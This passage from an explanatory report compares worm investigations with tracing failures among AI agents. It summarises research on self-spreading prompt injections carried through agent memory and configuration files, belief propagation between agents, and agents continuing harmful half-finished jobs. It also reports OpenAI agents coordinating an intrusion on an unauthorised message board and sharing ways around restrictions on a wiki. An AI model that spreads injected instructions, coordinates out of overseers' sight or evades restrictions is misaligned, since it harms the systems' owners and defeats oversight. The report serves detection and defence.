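Unit 42 recorded two new campaigns in April 2026, the second known as Mini Shai-Hulud. On 11 May attackers took over the release process of TanStack, a popular set of packages, and the worm reached packages linked to the AI company Mistral and others. According to Akamai, repositories that appeared to hold the worm's source code turned up on GitHub the next day. Paganini (2026) reports in *Shai-Hulud worm copycats emerge after source code leak* that a first copycat was using a modified version within days.

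The security company NCC Group was highly confident that the Mini Shai-Hulud worm came from a criminal group called TeamPCP. It also thought the worm had become a tool for multiple attackers, and expected attribution to get harder as the code circulated (Salivio, 2026, *Mini Shai-Hulud worm turns public, NCC Group warns*). Researchers studying Mirai could still compare its command servers, but a package worm that needs no server to spread may leave them less to compare.

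The code also shows only what a program can do. In an attack on four packages from the software company SAP, Snyk reported that the payload contained a working routine for publishing itself, but nobody had found a fifth infected package. The four infections alone could have come from an ordinary attack by one intruder. Responders still had good reason to treat it as a worm, because a single token on an infected computer could have let it spread.

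### The ChainDrop outbreak of August 2026

The best-documented package worm is ChainDrop, which reached hundreds of npm packages on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, divides the outbreak into two parts. In the first, an attacker took over the GitHub account of Jared Wray, who maintained keyv, a package with more than 150 million downloads a week. Between 09:35 and 10:28 UTC, the attacker published 11 infected packages through the release process of Wray's projects. In the second, the worm published another 433 between 09:38 and 13:20, using the credentials of at least a dozen unrelated organisations. The attacker's publishing and the worm's self-spreading therefore overlapped for 50 minutes.

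Automatic spreading is not the only possible explanation for so many unconnected organisations publishing an identical payload within hours, though Likhith argues that it is. The worm also sent stolen credentials to its operator, who could have fed them all into one publishing program.

The files in the packages support Likhith's conclusion. In the 11 packages that the attacker published, the payload was called Math_Symbol.js and came with a 30-kilobyte loading script. In the others, it was called math_init.js and came with an 11-kilobyte script. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) reports that the worm's publishing routine writes exactly this second pair of files. Investigators can therefore check the later packages against the worm's code, as they could check Code Red's probes against its code. An operator could still have run the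 worm's routine on one machine with a collection of stolen tokens. The registry's record of where each upload came from would be the best way to rule this out.

Likhith also searched about 44,000 public records of automated software builds for contact with the worm's server. Of the fifteen that matched, five were StepSecurity's own tests and ten came from Backstage, an open-source tool for developers. In one Backstage build, the payload contacted the server at 09:40:18, about five minutes after the infected keyv appeared. Backstage's tests were exposed immediately because they always installed the newest versions of packages. Likhith found no evidence that the worm had stolen lasting credentials there, so these records show it reaching a new victim but not spreading further.

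The number of packages overstates how far the worm spread. Three groups, belonging to at most three organisations, made up 293 of the 433 packages. One stolen credential can account for dozens of packages, so the number of compromised accounts is a better measure of spread. Counts of versions vary even more. Likhith counted 2,212 on the day of the attack, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported over 1,300 two days later.

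ChainDrop's operator had more control than Shai-Hulud's operator had used in November. The worm looked up the address of its control server in a record on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger. Unit 42 found that the operator changed this record on the day of the outbreak, which moved every infected machine to a new server without any change to the worm. The server could also send back code for the victim's machine to run, though it sent none when Unit 42 tested it with dummy data.

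| | Mirai | Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | ChainDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it reached new victims | Bots guessed passwords at random addresses | People installed infected packages | People installed infected packages |
| Who made the new copy | The operator's loader | The infected machine | The infected machine, after the attacker's first 11 packages |
| Central control | Reports, infection and attack orders | Remote commands, apparently unused | Stolen data, and code sent to victims |
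| If the operator's servers went offline | Spread would stop | Spread would continue | Spread would continue |

The blockchain also preserved evidence about the operator. Unit 42 found that the operator registered the first three server names within eight seconds of each other on 22 May and created the blockchain record on 25 May, about ten weeks before the attack. The Shai-Hulud source code had become public less than two weeks before the record was created, so anyone could have copied it. The close resemblance between ChainDrop's code and the November worm's is therefore weak evidence that the same people were responsible.

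Analysts who read the same program disagreed about some of its details. Likhith and Unit 42 both reported that the worm shut down on computers set to Russian, and Likhith took this as a sign of Russian-speaking operators. Datadog Security Labs found that the test for Russian always returns "no", so the code's message about Russian never appears. If Datadog is right, the others mistakenly assumed that the code does what it seems meant to do, as MIT's students had with the Berkeley address.

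### Records that replace the telescope

A package worm sends nothing to unused addresses, so a network telescope does not record it. Tracing traffic between victims doesn't help much either, because one victim uploads a package to npm and another downloads it, and their computers never contact each other. The upload and the download both look like ordinary work. Investigators have to reconstruct the outbreak from the records of the services it passed through.

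| Record | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing times at the registry | When each infected version appeared and under which account | One stolen credential can produce dozens of packages within minutes |
| Archived GitHub activity | Changes to code, including some that the attacker later deleted | It names the account, not the person using it |
| Public log of signed packages | Which source code and build process a package came from | An attacker who controls the source gets a valid signature |
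| Repositories of stolen data | A minimum number of victims | One victim's data may appear under another's account |
| Logs of software builds | Whether a particular machine ran the payload | Most machines keep no such logs, or keep them private |

Datadog combined several of these to reconstruct the keyv attack. The earliest malicious change it recovered dates from 09:02:37, more than half an hour before the package appeared on npm. At 09:08 someone posted a comment from the maintainer's account warning people not to publish anything until there had been an investigation. Wray and the attacker may have been using the account at the same time, but investigators cannot tell from the record who wrote the comment.

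GitHub announced the new keyv version at 11:28, almost two hours after npm had begun to distribute it. Anyone who dated the attack from GitHub's announcements would have wrongly placed the infected keyv after many of the packages the worm published later.

The signing log was easy to misunderstand. It correctly recorded that keyv's normal build process had produced the infected package from a particular version of the source code. The attacker had changed that source code, so the signature was valid and automated checks accepted the package.

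These records rarely give a complete infection tree. They show when an account published an infected package, but not which earlier package infected the account. To find that out, investigators need to know what the owner's computers had installed. Usually only the owner has this information, and a developer may have installed several infected packages in the same hour.

Cleaning up can also restart the outbreak. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes cases handled by the security company Sygnia in which victims used their own infected packages internally, so they risked bringing the worm back when they rebuilt a computer and reinstalled their software. The 1988 worm returned to cleaned machines from neighbouring ones, but here a machine could be reinfected even if every other computer in the building was clean, and blocking traffic between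 machines would not prevent this. Victims have to replace the stolen credentials and rebuild their packages from source code they know to be clean.

Old copies also reappear. In September 2026, after a gap of 111 days, Aikido found four new npm releases carrying a Shai-Hulud payload that researchers had already documented, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026). A forgotten token or an old infected package could have let the worm resume by itself, but since the code was public, someone could also have released it again. The payload would look the same either way, so investigators would have to find out whether the owners of the accounts that published the four releases had installed an infected package beforehand.

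## Spread and shared causes among AI agents: experiments and field data

A package worm spreads when a new victim's computer runs code that another victim published, but AI agents can pass on a behaviour in ordinary text. A language model receives its owner's instructions, a colleague's email, a web page and another agent's message as one stream of text, called its context, and cannot reliably tell who wrote which part. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which is placing text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction.

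Many agents also keep notes between sessions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, stores its instructions and memories in files and loads them into the context at the start of every session. If an agent copies a stranger's message into one of these files, it will read the message in the next session as though its owner had written it. If it also sends the text to other agents, both the file and the message are carriers, meaning that they pass a behaviour from one agent to another. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, searched the source code of three agent programs and found 31 places that could serve as lasting carriers. They also got an injected behaviour to travel three hops between agents running different programs, so agents don't need the same software to infect each other.

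Agents can also go wrong together without contact. Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its responses, so an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest. Their owners may also give them the same instructions, tools and documents. Any shared factor that affects each agent separately is a common cause.

### AgentWorm: chains of up to five agents

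Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, ran several OpenClaw agents on one computer. Each agent had its own files, and the agents were connected only by a simulated group chat. The researchers planted instructions in one agent's main configuration file, then let the agents run without intervening. The infected agent had up to three attempts at each victim. A trial succeeded only if the victim wrote the instructions into its own configuration file, carried out the payload after a restart, and then passed the instructions on while answering a routine message in a new chat.

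This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate varied by model, from 84% with Minimax-M2.5 to 40% with Kimi-K2.5. In a further test, the researchers followed 90 chains of infection, 30 for each way of passing on the instructions, for at most five hops each.

| What the infected agent passed on | Success in single trials, all five models | Mean chain length (at most 5) | Success per hop in the chains |
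|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 | 86% |
| A recommendation to install an add-on package | 82% | 4.8 | 96% |
| The instructions themselves, as chat text | 55% | 3.0 | 74% |

Because the experiment stopped at five hops, it doesn't show how far the longer chains would have gone. Judging by the figures, about 24 of the 30 package chains were still spreading at that point, while nearly all the chat-text chains had already broken. The model rewords chat text at each hop, so an order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, whereas a web page or package stays the same however many agents recommend it. With Minimax-M2.5, which the researchers apparently used for the chains, chat text succeeded in 96% of single trials but only 74% of hops. The single-trial success rate is therefore a poor guide to how far a behaviour will spread.

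Zhang and colleagues also projected infection curves for 40,000 agents, using the success rates from the trials and assuming that every agent meets five others in each round of contact. With Minimax-M2.5, each infected agent would infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others in the first round. The projection levels off at 95% to 97% infected if owners clean 5% of the infected agents per round, and at 37% to 58% if they clean half. The researchers did not measure how many agents a typical agent meets, although this number matters as much as the success rate. With only one contact per round and half the infected agents cleaned, the projected outbreak dies out. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where people read the chats and agents have other messages to attend to.

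The infections left clear traces. In all 90 trials that followed an infected agent through five restarts, the planted text was still in the configuration file at the end, because no agent removed it unprompted.

Damage was a less reliable sign of infection. When the researchers blocked the commands the payloads needed, no payload ran, but 75% of the victims still wrote the instructions into their files and 70% still passed them on. An investigator who looked only for agents that had done harm would miss these victims and leave gaps in the infection tree wherever one of them linked two others.

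When the researchers instead ran the agents' tools in a container that throws away changes to files, no agent became infected. The agents could still read the same messages, so this is good evidence that the configuration file was the essential carrier.

### Exact copies and copies that drift

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an AI system that OpenAI trained to search for attacks on its models, so that the company could fix weaknesses before release. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that this kind of search had produced prompt injections that made an agent copy them into its own emails and files. In the simplest case, an assistant answering an email copied the full injection into its reply, where the next reader's assistant would find it.

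CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the self-repeating injections in June, while training GPT-5.6. The agents that followed them ran on GPT-5.4-mini or, in a multi-step test through the chat service Slack, on GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given the attacking system the goal of making injections repeat themselves, so the finding shows that such injections are possible but is little evidence of how often they would arise. The company saw no effects outside simulated tool calls and no sign of such injections in real incidents.

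An investigator could trace an injection that copies itself word for word by searching the agents' outgoing mail for it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied a case that is harder to trace, in which agents adopt ideas and pass them on in their own words. The researchers set six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief, such as devotion to whales or the supremacy of AI over people, and a drive to spread it. This agent could only send direct messages. At the end, another AI model read every agent's memory file, and the researchers counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the belief.

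Harmless beliefs generally spread better than harmful ones. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune.

Much of the spread came directly from the first agent. When it could reach only one other agent, which could in turn reach the rest, the belief usually stopped at that second agent. A log of messages from the ordinary set-up would therefore look rather like one outsider working through a list of victims, although some victims did spread the belief to others.

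The researchers also tested longer chains, in which agents met in pairs, exchanged messages, and then lost everything except their files. Some beliefs kept spreading for up to ten hops while their content changed. A belief in American dominance turned into a technical note about depending on the type of computer the agents ran on. A campaign for AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds that recognise one another. In one plotted chain, the infection rate held steady while the original belief faded. A signature based on the first message would miss the agents infected later in such a chain.

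Similar wording can also suggest a connection where there is none. The researchers developed each belief separately, using an AI model to rewrite the messages and keeping the versions that spread best. Whatever the belief, the successful versions tended to pick up the same vocabulary, including "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes". Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that models may associate such words with the spread of ideas. If so, two groups of agents could start to sound alike without any contact.

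### RogueHandoff: agents that continue someone else's harmful work

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested only how agents respond once something harmful reaches them. Infected agents did not have to reach their victims, as they did in AgentWorm and the mind-virus experiments. The paper's benchmark, RogueHandoff, has 20 scenarios, such as handling a refund, releasing software or protecting medical records. Each agent was given each scenario in three forms: an ordinary task, a direct request to do something prohibited, and a half-finished job that another model had already steered towards the prohibited action. In the third form, the agent was told only to continue. The researchers counted harm only when the agent carried out the prohibited action.

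| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after a half-finished job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents that rarely did harm on their own often continued harm that someone else had begun. Where the researchers cut off the half-finished job also mattered. One of the GLM models did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the cut left a complete action in the record, and in none of the 38 where the cut fell in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text.

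Wu and colleagues present this as one ingredient of an epidemic among agents, and they say they did not observe an epidemic. They created the exposure themselves by having a modified Qwen model write the half-finished jobs, and no agent passed anything on. The low rates on ordinary tasks are also uncertain. Each model did each task once, and a model that did harm 13.9% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing none over 20 tasks.

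The same team checked whether agents that seem to work separately can reach each other. They examined 14 setups for running AI agents on test tasks, often many at once. One popular tool, mini-SWE-agent, starts each agent in its own container, a closed-off software environment, but by default the containers share a network. The researchers placed three new markers in one container and read all three from another. The transfer failed when they turned the network off. A different tool, Harbor, gave each task its own network, and the same kind of request got no answer.

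Wu and colleagues gave the receiving container the sender's address, so they showed that a path existed but not that an agent would find it. Still, an investigator can't conclude that agents failed independently just because their owner gave them separate tasks and containers.

### Agents that met on message boards

The strongest evidence of agents influencing each other outside experiments comes from reports on OpenAI's systems, which Wu and colleagues summarise. During an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to share information and coordinate. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, counted roughly 1,200 participants on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that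 used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks.

In a separate episode, someone reconstructed the edit history of a public wiki called DSEWiki and found about 18,000 posts from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. Some of these agents exchanged answers and ways to get around restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used a public wiki as a shared message board.

These records show contact, which is more evidence than most investigators have, but they don't show how so many agents came to the same place. Wu and colleagues list several possibilities: an unnoticed communication channel, something in the tasks that all the agents received, independent discovery, or information already on the public web. Any of these could explain why the agents ended up on one board.

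How the agents found the board and how a strategy spread among them are separate questions. A common input could have led the agents there one by one, and some could then have adopted methods they read about from others. That would make it a mixed epidemic, like the shigellosis outbreak at the music festival. To test for this, an investigator would need to know what each agent had read before it first used a given method, which a count of participants and messages does not show.

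Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, connected tens of thousands of them at its peak, and its public posts are another source of evidence on whether agents influence each other. Researchers disagree about what the posts show. There is evidence that hostility spreads within threads. There is also evidence that the posts agents comment on have no measurable influence on them, that communities attract similar agents without changing them, and that people prompted some of the most striking behaviour.

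These findings can all be true. Agents in a hostile thread have all read the same opening post, which may provoke each of them separately. Agents in one community may have written alike before they joined. Comparing an agent's writing before and after it read a post controls for lasting differences between agents, but not for new instructions its owner gave in the meantime.

### Agents that fail alike without contact

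To judge whether similar failures are a sign of spread, an investigator needs to know how similar failures are among agents that have had no contact. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using recorded answers to multiple-choice questions that each model had answered alone. Among 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. In another set, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

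Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, all the good models will be "wrong" in the same way. But the reason for the agreement matters little to an investigator. If models from different companies often make the same mistake without any contact, the same mistake in two agents is weak evidence that one passed it to the other.

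In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a system with three agents. Two classified records of network traffic by how dangerous they were, and the third decided between them. The two classifiers were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of 82,332 records. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of the records (19.3% × 19.7%), but both were wrong on 13.4%, or 3.53 times as many.

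One classifier combined the votes of 500 decision trees, and the other looked up the five most similar past cases. Both had learned from the same data, so the result shows how large an effect a common cause can have even when the programs use different methods. Neither classifier was a language model, so the 3.53 should not be applied to agents based on language models.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured language models in 18,000 missions where one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran mistral-small-24b, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one did. This figure alone does not separate spread from a common cause, since the second agent may have failed because of what it received from the first.

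The researchers also replaced one agent's model without changing how the agents handed off work. Failures then coincided significantly less often, which points to weaknesses that two copies of a model share. Choosing the replacement from a different company made no further difference. This is among the cleaner designs in the field because it changes the suspected common cause while keeping the contact between agents the same.

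A common cause can also lie outside the model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulates panels of three reviewers who decide by majority vote and don't influence one another. The panels failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks when their tools worked, and on 97.8% when the reviewers depended on the same faulty tool. A shared fault in what the reviewers observed, or in the documents they retrieved, had a similar effect.

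### AI-driven worms

In all these cases the AI agents were the possible victims, but an AI agent can also attack ordinary computers. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026) built the prototype worm that runs on an open AI model on a single graphics processor. They released it from one machine into an isolated network of 33 others, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each run lasted seven days, and nobody intervened.

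Over 15 runs, the worm took control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4. The longest chains of infection reached seven generations. These figures are weak evidence of how far such a worm would spread elsewhere, because the researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine and installed no defensive software.

The worm worked out a separate attack for each machine. Some machines had published software flaws, and others had default passwords or faulty settings. The researchers labelled each link in their infection trees with the weakness the worm used, and the labels vary along a single line of descent. Investigators therefore could not recognise such an outbreak by looking for one exploit, as they did with Slammer.

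The variety of entry methods is also no evidence against a worm. In 1988 investigators found that the same step followed each of the four ways in. Guan and colleagues' worm also relied on a common step after breaking in, using ready-made tools to install and start its copies. These tools succeeded on 88% of the machines it had broken into. An investigator who captured the program on several machines would probably recognise it, however it had entered. But the worm sometimes rewrote parts of its own code to get past obstacles, and the researchers deliberately left out features that would hide it, so a criminal version could be harder to match.

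The worm also left a trace that older worms did not. Infected machines without a suitable graphics processor could not run the model, so they sent their requests to infected machines that could. This traffic links victims after the break-in, but it doesn't necessarily show which machine infected which, because the worm sent requests elsewhere when a machine was overloaded or unavailable.

The growth curve was less helpful because the number of infected machines rose in roughly a straight line and then slowed, without the exponential start that Staniford's model predicts. A network of 33 machines leaves little room for exponential growth, and the copies reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine. An investigator with only the infection timeline might have suspected a single outside attacker working at a steady pace.

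Timing could also mislead investigators. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm was given public information about these flaws and took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Code Red's author had to write the worm after eEye announced the flaw it used, but an AI-driven worm that is already running could begin using a flaw soon after its announcement. Its attacks would then be mixed with those of other attackers who had read the announcement.

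Outside attackers who use AI agents, such as the operators of Artex, can vary their attacks in the same way, so varied exploits don't show whether the victims are attacking each other.

Guan and colleagues did not treat the worm's logs as reliable evidence of spread, because the worm could alter its own code. They used the logs to establish the order of events, and separately probed each machine to see whether the worm was running there and what access it had. They counted an infection only when the logs and the probes both showed it.

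## Applying the worm investigators' tests to AI agent failures

In most of the experiments with agents, the researchers knew where the trouble had started because they had planted it. Someone who runs hundreds of agents and finds dozens misbehaving on the same day has to work backwards from the failures, as investigators of computer worms do. The worm investigators' tests can help, but several of them work less well on agents than on computers.

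### How agents differ from infected computers

The Morris worm could run on only two kinds of computer, so investigators could learn something from which machines escaped. Copies of one model share nearly every weakness, so none of the agents in an identical fleet is immune. An agent that escapes either was not exposed to the cause or happened not to fail, since a model's responses vary from run to run. Buying agents from different companies may not add much variety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

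A carrier can also change as it travels. Slammer sent the same 376 bytes to every victim, but agents pass ideas on in their own words.

Sometimes the same failure appears in many conversations with no carrier between them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, which then began to flatter users excessively. In May a change to the system prompt (the standing instructions) of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, use both cases to illustrate faults in a system's design that can cause whole classes of incidents. Such faults can be hard to find, even for the developer. OpenAI thought the flattery might have come from a combination of several training changes that had each looked beneficial.

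Finally, a worm that scans at random treats all addresses alike, while an agent writes to colleagues it knows and reads their shared folders. Agents in contact therefore probably have similar tasks, tools and documents, and may fail alike because of any of these similarities.

Investigators can test a failing agent more easily than a worm. The MIT team had to decompile much of the Morris worm before they could infect a test machine with it. If the records exist, an operator can start a fresh copy of a failing agent in minutes and give it the same input. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that incident reports give the exact model version and settings such as the random seed.

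### Searching the input for a carrier

Investigators can collect everything a failing agent read before it failed, which is the equivalent of capturing a worm. They can compare the inputs of several failing agents and look for a passage that healthy agents doing the same work did not receive. They can then rerun one of the failing agents many times without the passage, and add the passage to the input of fresh copies. If the agents fail less often without the passage and more often with it, the passage contributes to the failure.

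This would not show that the behaviour spreads, because an outsider could have sent the same prompt injection to every agent. Investigators also need to check whether a failing agent writes the passage, or its own version of it, somewhere other agents will read it. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish how often the behaviour starts by itself, whether a path exists between agents, and whether an agent that receives the behaviour acts on it.

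EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in 2025, shows what evidence outsiders lack when they try this. An email with hidden instructions could make the office assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could work out from public advisories roughly what happened, but not why Copilot obeyed the email. To explain that, they say, investigators would need logs of the email and the assistant's intermediate steps, its written reasoning, and a record of changes to Microsoft's defences.

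Even the developer may no longer have such logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. If an instruction sat in an agent's memory file for six weeks before it did harm, investigators would find the file but perhaps not the message that put the instruction there. Such delays may be common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers put faults into the messages between agents over 29,000 runs, and 21% of the failures gave no immediate signal.

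Corrupted data can also be a carrier, even if it contains no instructions. Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrate this with agents that analyse a company's quarterly revenue. One agent calculates growth rates larger than the company's total revenue. Later agents pass the corrupted figures on because they look plausible at each step, which obscures the original mistake, and a search for suspicious commands would find nothing.

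*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, suggests paraphrasing messages between agents, which blocks many hidden codes. But paraphrasing would also destroy the exact wording an investigator might search for, so the operator would need to keep the original messages.

### Decoy inboxes and fake tools

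A network telescope works because worms try addresses that nobody uses. An unused inbox that no agent knows about would receive nothing, so the operator has to list it among the agents' contacts and make sure that no legitimate task involves it.

Suppose each agent has 50 contacts, two of which are decoys, and an infected agent writes to five contacts at random. The chance that it misses both decoys is (45 × 44)/(50 × 49), or about 81%, so a single infected agent would contact a decoy only about 19% of the time. With ten infected agents, the chance that at least one contacts a decoy is about 88%. The real chance is probably lower, because agents tend to write to the colleagues they usually work with.

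A message to a decoy is a sign that something is wrong, and it may contain the carrier. But a model update that made every agent send too many messages would also fill the decoy's inbox, so investigators would still have to check whether the senders had received a similar message beforehand.

Decoys can also sit among an agent's tools. In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) added three fake tools and five fake credentials to agents in a simulated workplace, along with a list of approved values such as known bank accounts. They tried 512 attacks on each model. The system raised an alarm for 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini obeyed (90.7%) and for none of 485 runs of ordinary tasks.

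The fake tools accounted for few of the detections. On GPT-4o-mini, agents triggered them 15 times, while the approved list caught something 120 times. On Llama 3.3, nothing triggered them. The paper also reports that the system caught all 125 successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, but a later comparison lists no successful attacks on that model, so this figure is hard to interpret. The system raised no false alarms in 485 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.79%. At that rate, a fleet that carried out 20,000 tasks a day would have about 158 false alarms daily.

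An alarm shows that an agent did something it shouldn't have, but not why. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an open-source detector that gives an agent five fake tools named like administrators' consoles. It counts every call to one of them as a confirmed injection because no harmless request should lead there. But an agent might call the same tool on its own initiative, seeking extra privileges to finish a hard task, and the detector would wrongly report an attack.

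Researchers know more about whether decoys catch attackers than about how much decoys add to other defences. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare decoys with a control group that has the same other protections but no decoys. Agents may also learn to spot decoys. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one AI hacking tool correctly identified open-source decoy machines in 97% of cases when its instructions listed clues for spotting them, and in 19% without the clues. More encouragingly, Rassul and Rashid found that agents called the fake tools 87 times across all the models, even when an injected message described a fake tool as a trap.

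### Isolated agents

Worm investigators could rarely watch a vulnerable machine that no infected machine contacted. An operator of AI agents can arrange the equivalent by running some agents with the same model, instructions, tools and mix of tasks as the rest, but without messages, files or memories from other agents.

If these isolated agents fail as often as the connected ones, a common cause is enough to explain the failures. If there are enough isolated agents and none fail, contact probably matters. Suppose 8% of the connected agents fail. If a common cause acted on each agent separately, there would be about a 19% chance (0.92²⁰) that none of 20 isolated agents would fail, so a small control group proves little. With 50 isolated agents, the chance falls to about 1.5%.

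Isolation is easy to get wrong. Agents in separate containers may still share a network, as Wu and colleagues found, and agents can also affect each other by editing a shared document. Operators can prevent this by giving the isolated agents a copy of the documents made before the failures began, but the test then changes both the documents and the agents' contacts, and either change could explain a different result.

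A difference between the two groups also doesn't prove that a behaviour spreads. Reid and colleagues describe failures that arise only when agents interact. For example, agents may keep handing an ambiguous task back and forth until they use up the computing budget. Isolated agents would not do this, but only the task has passed between the agents.

### Failure times and updates

To draw an infection timeline for agents, investigators note when each agent first failed. They also mark every change that reached many agents at once, even routine ones such as a new model version, an edited prompt, a software release or a revised document. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a new model version can fundamentally change how a whole group of agents behaves.

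Ordinary software faults are often a plausible cause of agent failures. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects. They attributed 28.0% to mismatched data formats and 21.9% to "dependency drift", meaning changes in outside software that the agent relies on. Either kind of fault can appear on the same day in every agent that uses the same component. They also found that limited logging often hid the cause. But developers reported these faults and fixed them in code, so the percentages can't be applied to misbehaviour by agents in general.

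In the simplest case, a common cause produces a sudden jump in failures after a change, and spread produces a gradual rise. Both patterns can mislead. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* reports that Singapore's framework advises organisations to consider rolling agents out gradually. Suppose an operator gives a faulty update to 1%, then 5%, 20% and 50% of 1,000 agents on successive days, and 40% of the updated agents fail. Total failures would reach 4, 20, 80 and then 200, much like the early growth of a worm.

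Spread from agent to agent can also look like a sudden jump in failures. If agents load their memory files only at the start of a session and the operator restarts them all at nine each morning, agents infected at different times the day before will start to misbehave together. The Witty worm's burst of infections at a military site was similarly misleading, because it came from sensors monitoring the same traffic.

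A gradual rollout can help show whether an update is causing failures or the failures are spreading between agents, if the operator chooses at random which agents get the update first and keeps a record. If only updated agents fail, regardless of which agents they talk to, the update is probably the cause. If agents on the old version begin to fail after reading messages from updated ones, the behaviour is probably spreading, though the update may have started it.

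### Who wrote what each agent read

To build an infection tree for agents, investigators need a log entry for every item an agent reads, showing the time, the version of the item and who wrote it. They can then link each failing agent to agents that failed earlier and whose writing it had read.

Such links are much weaker evidence of spread among agents than they were for Witty, where only about 1% of matches would have arisen by chance, because agents read far more from one another. If an agent reads items by 30 randomly chosen colleagues in a day and 8% of the fleet has failed, the chance that at least one of the 30 has failed is 1 − 0.92³⁰, or about 92%. Nearly every failing agent would have a possible "parent" even if nothing had spread. Investigators therefore have to check how many healthy agents had also read something by a failing agent.

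Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why investigators may be unable to say which agent caused an outcome. The records may be incomplete, they may be complete but leave the decisive step hard to identify, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logs help with the first two but not with the third, where an infection tree would wrongly trace the harm to a single starting agent.

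A message log alone may not show what carried a failure from one agent to another. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was the list. Other agents that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

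The request reached Sonnet as a message, but after that the file alone was enough to spread the belief. Reid and colleagues suggest tagging every shared file with who created it and on what evidence. A tag would have shown that an agent had created the file rather than found it. The agents ran on different models, but this did not stop the false belief from spreading.

### A worked example with 1,000 agents

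In an invented example, a company runs 1,000 agents, and 80 of them fail in one week. An investigator learns that 200 agents had read a file written by an agent that failed early. Of those 200 agents, 49 failed (24.5%), compared with 31 of the 800 that had not read the file (3.9%). Readers were about six times as likely to fail, so the investigator suspects that the file is a carrier.

But the agents had two different tasks, and the picture changes when the investigator separates them.

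| | Readers that failed | Others that failed |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 49 of 200 (24.5%) | 31 of 800 (3.9%) |
| Task A | 48 of 160 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Task B | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 19 of 760 (2.5%) |

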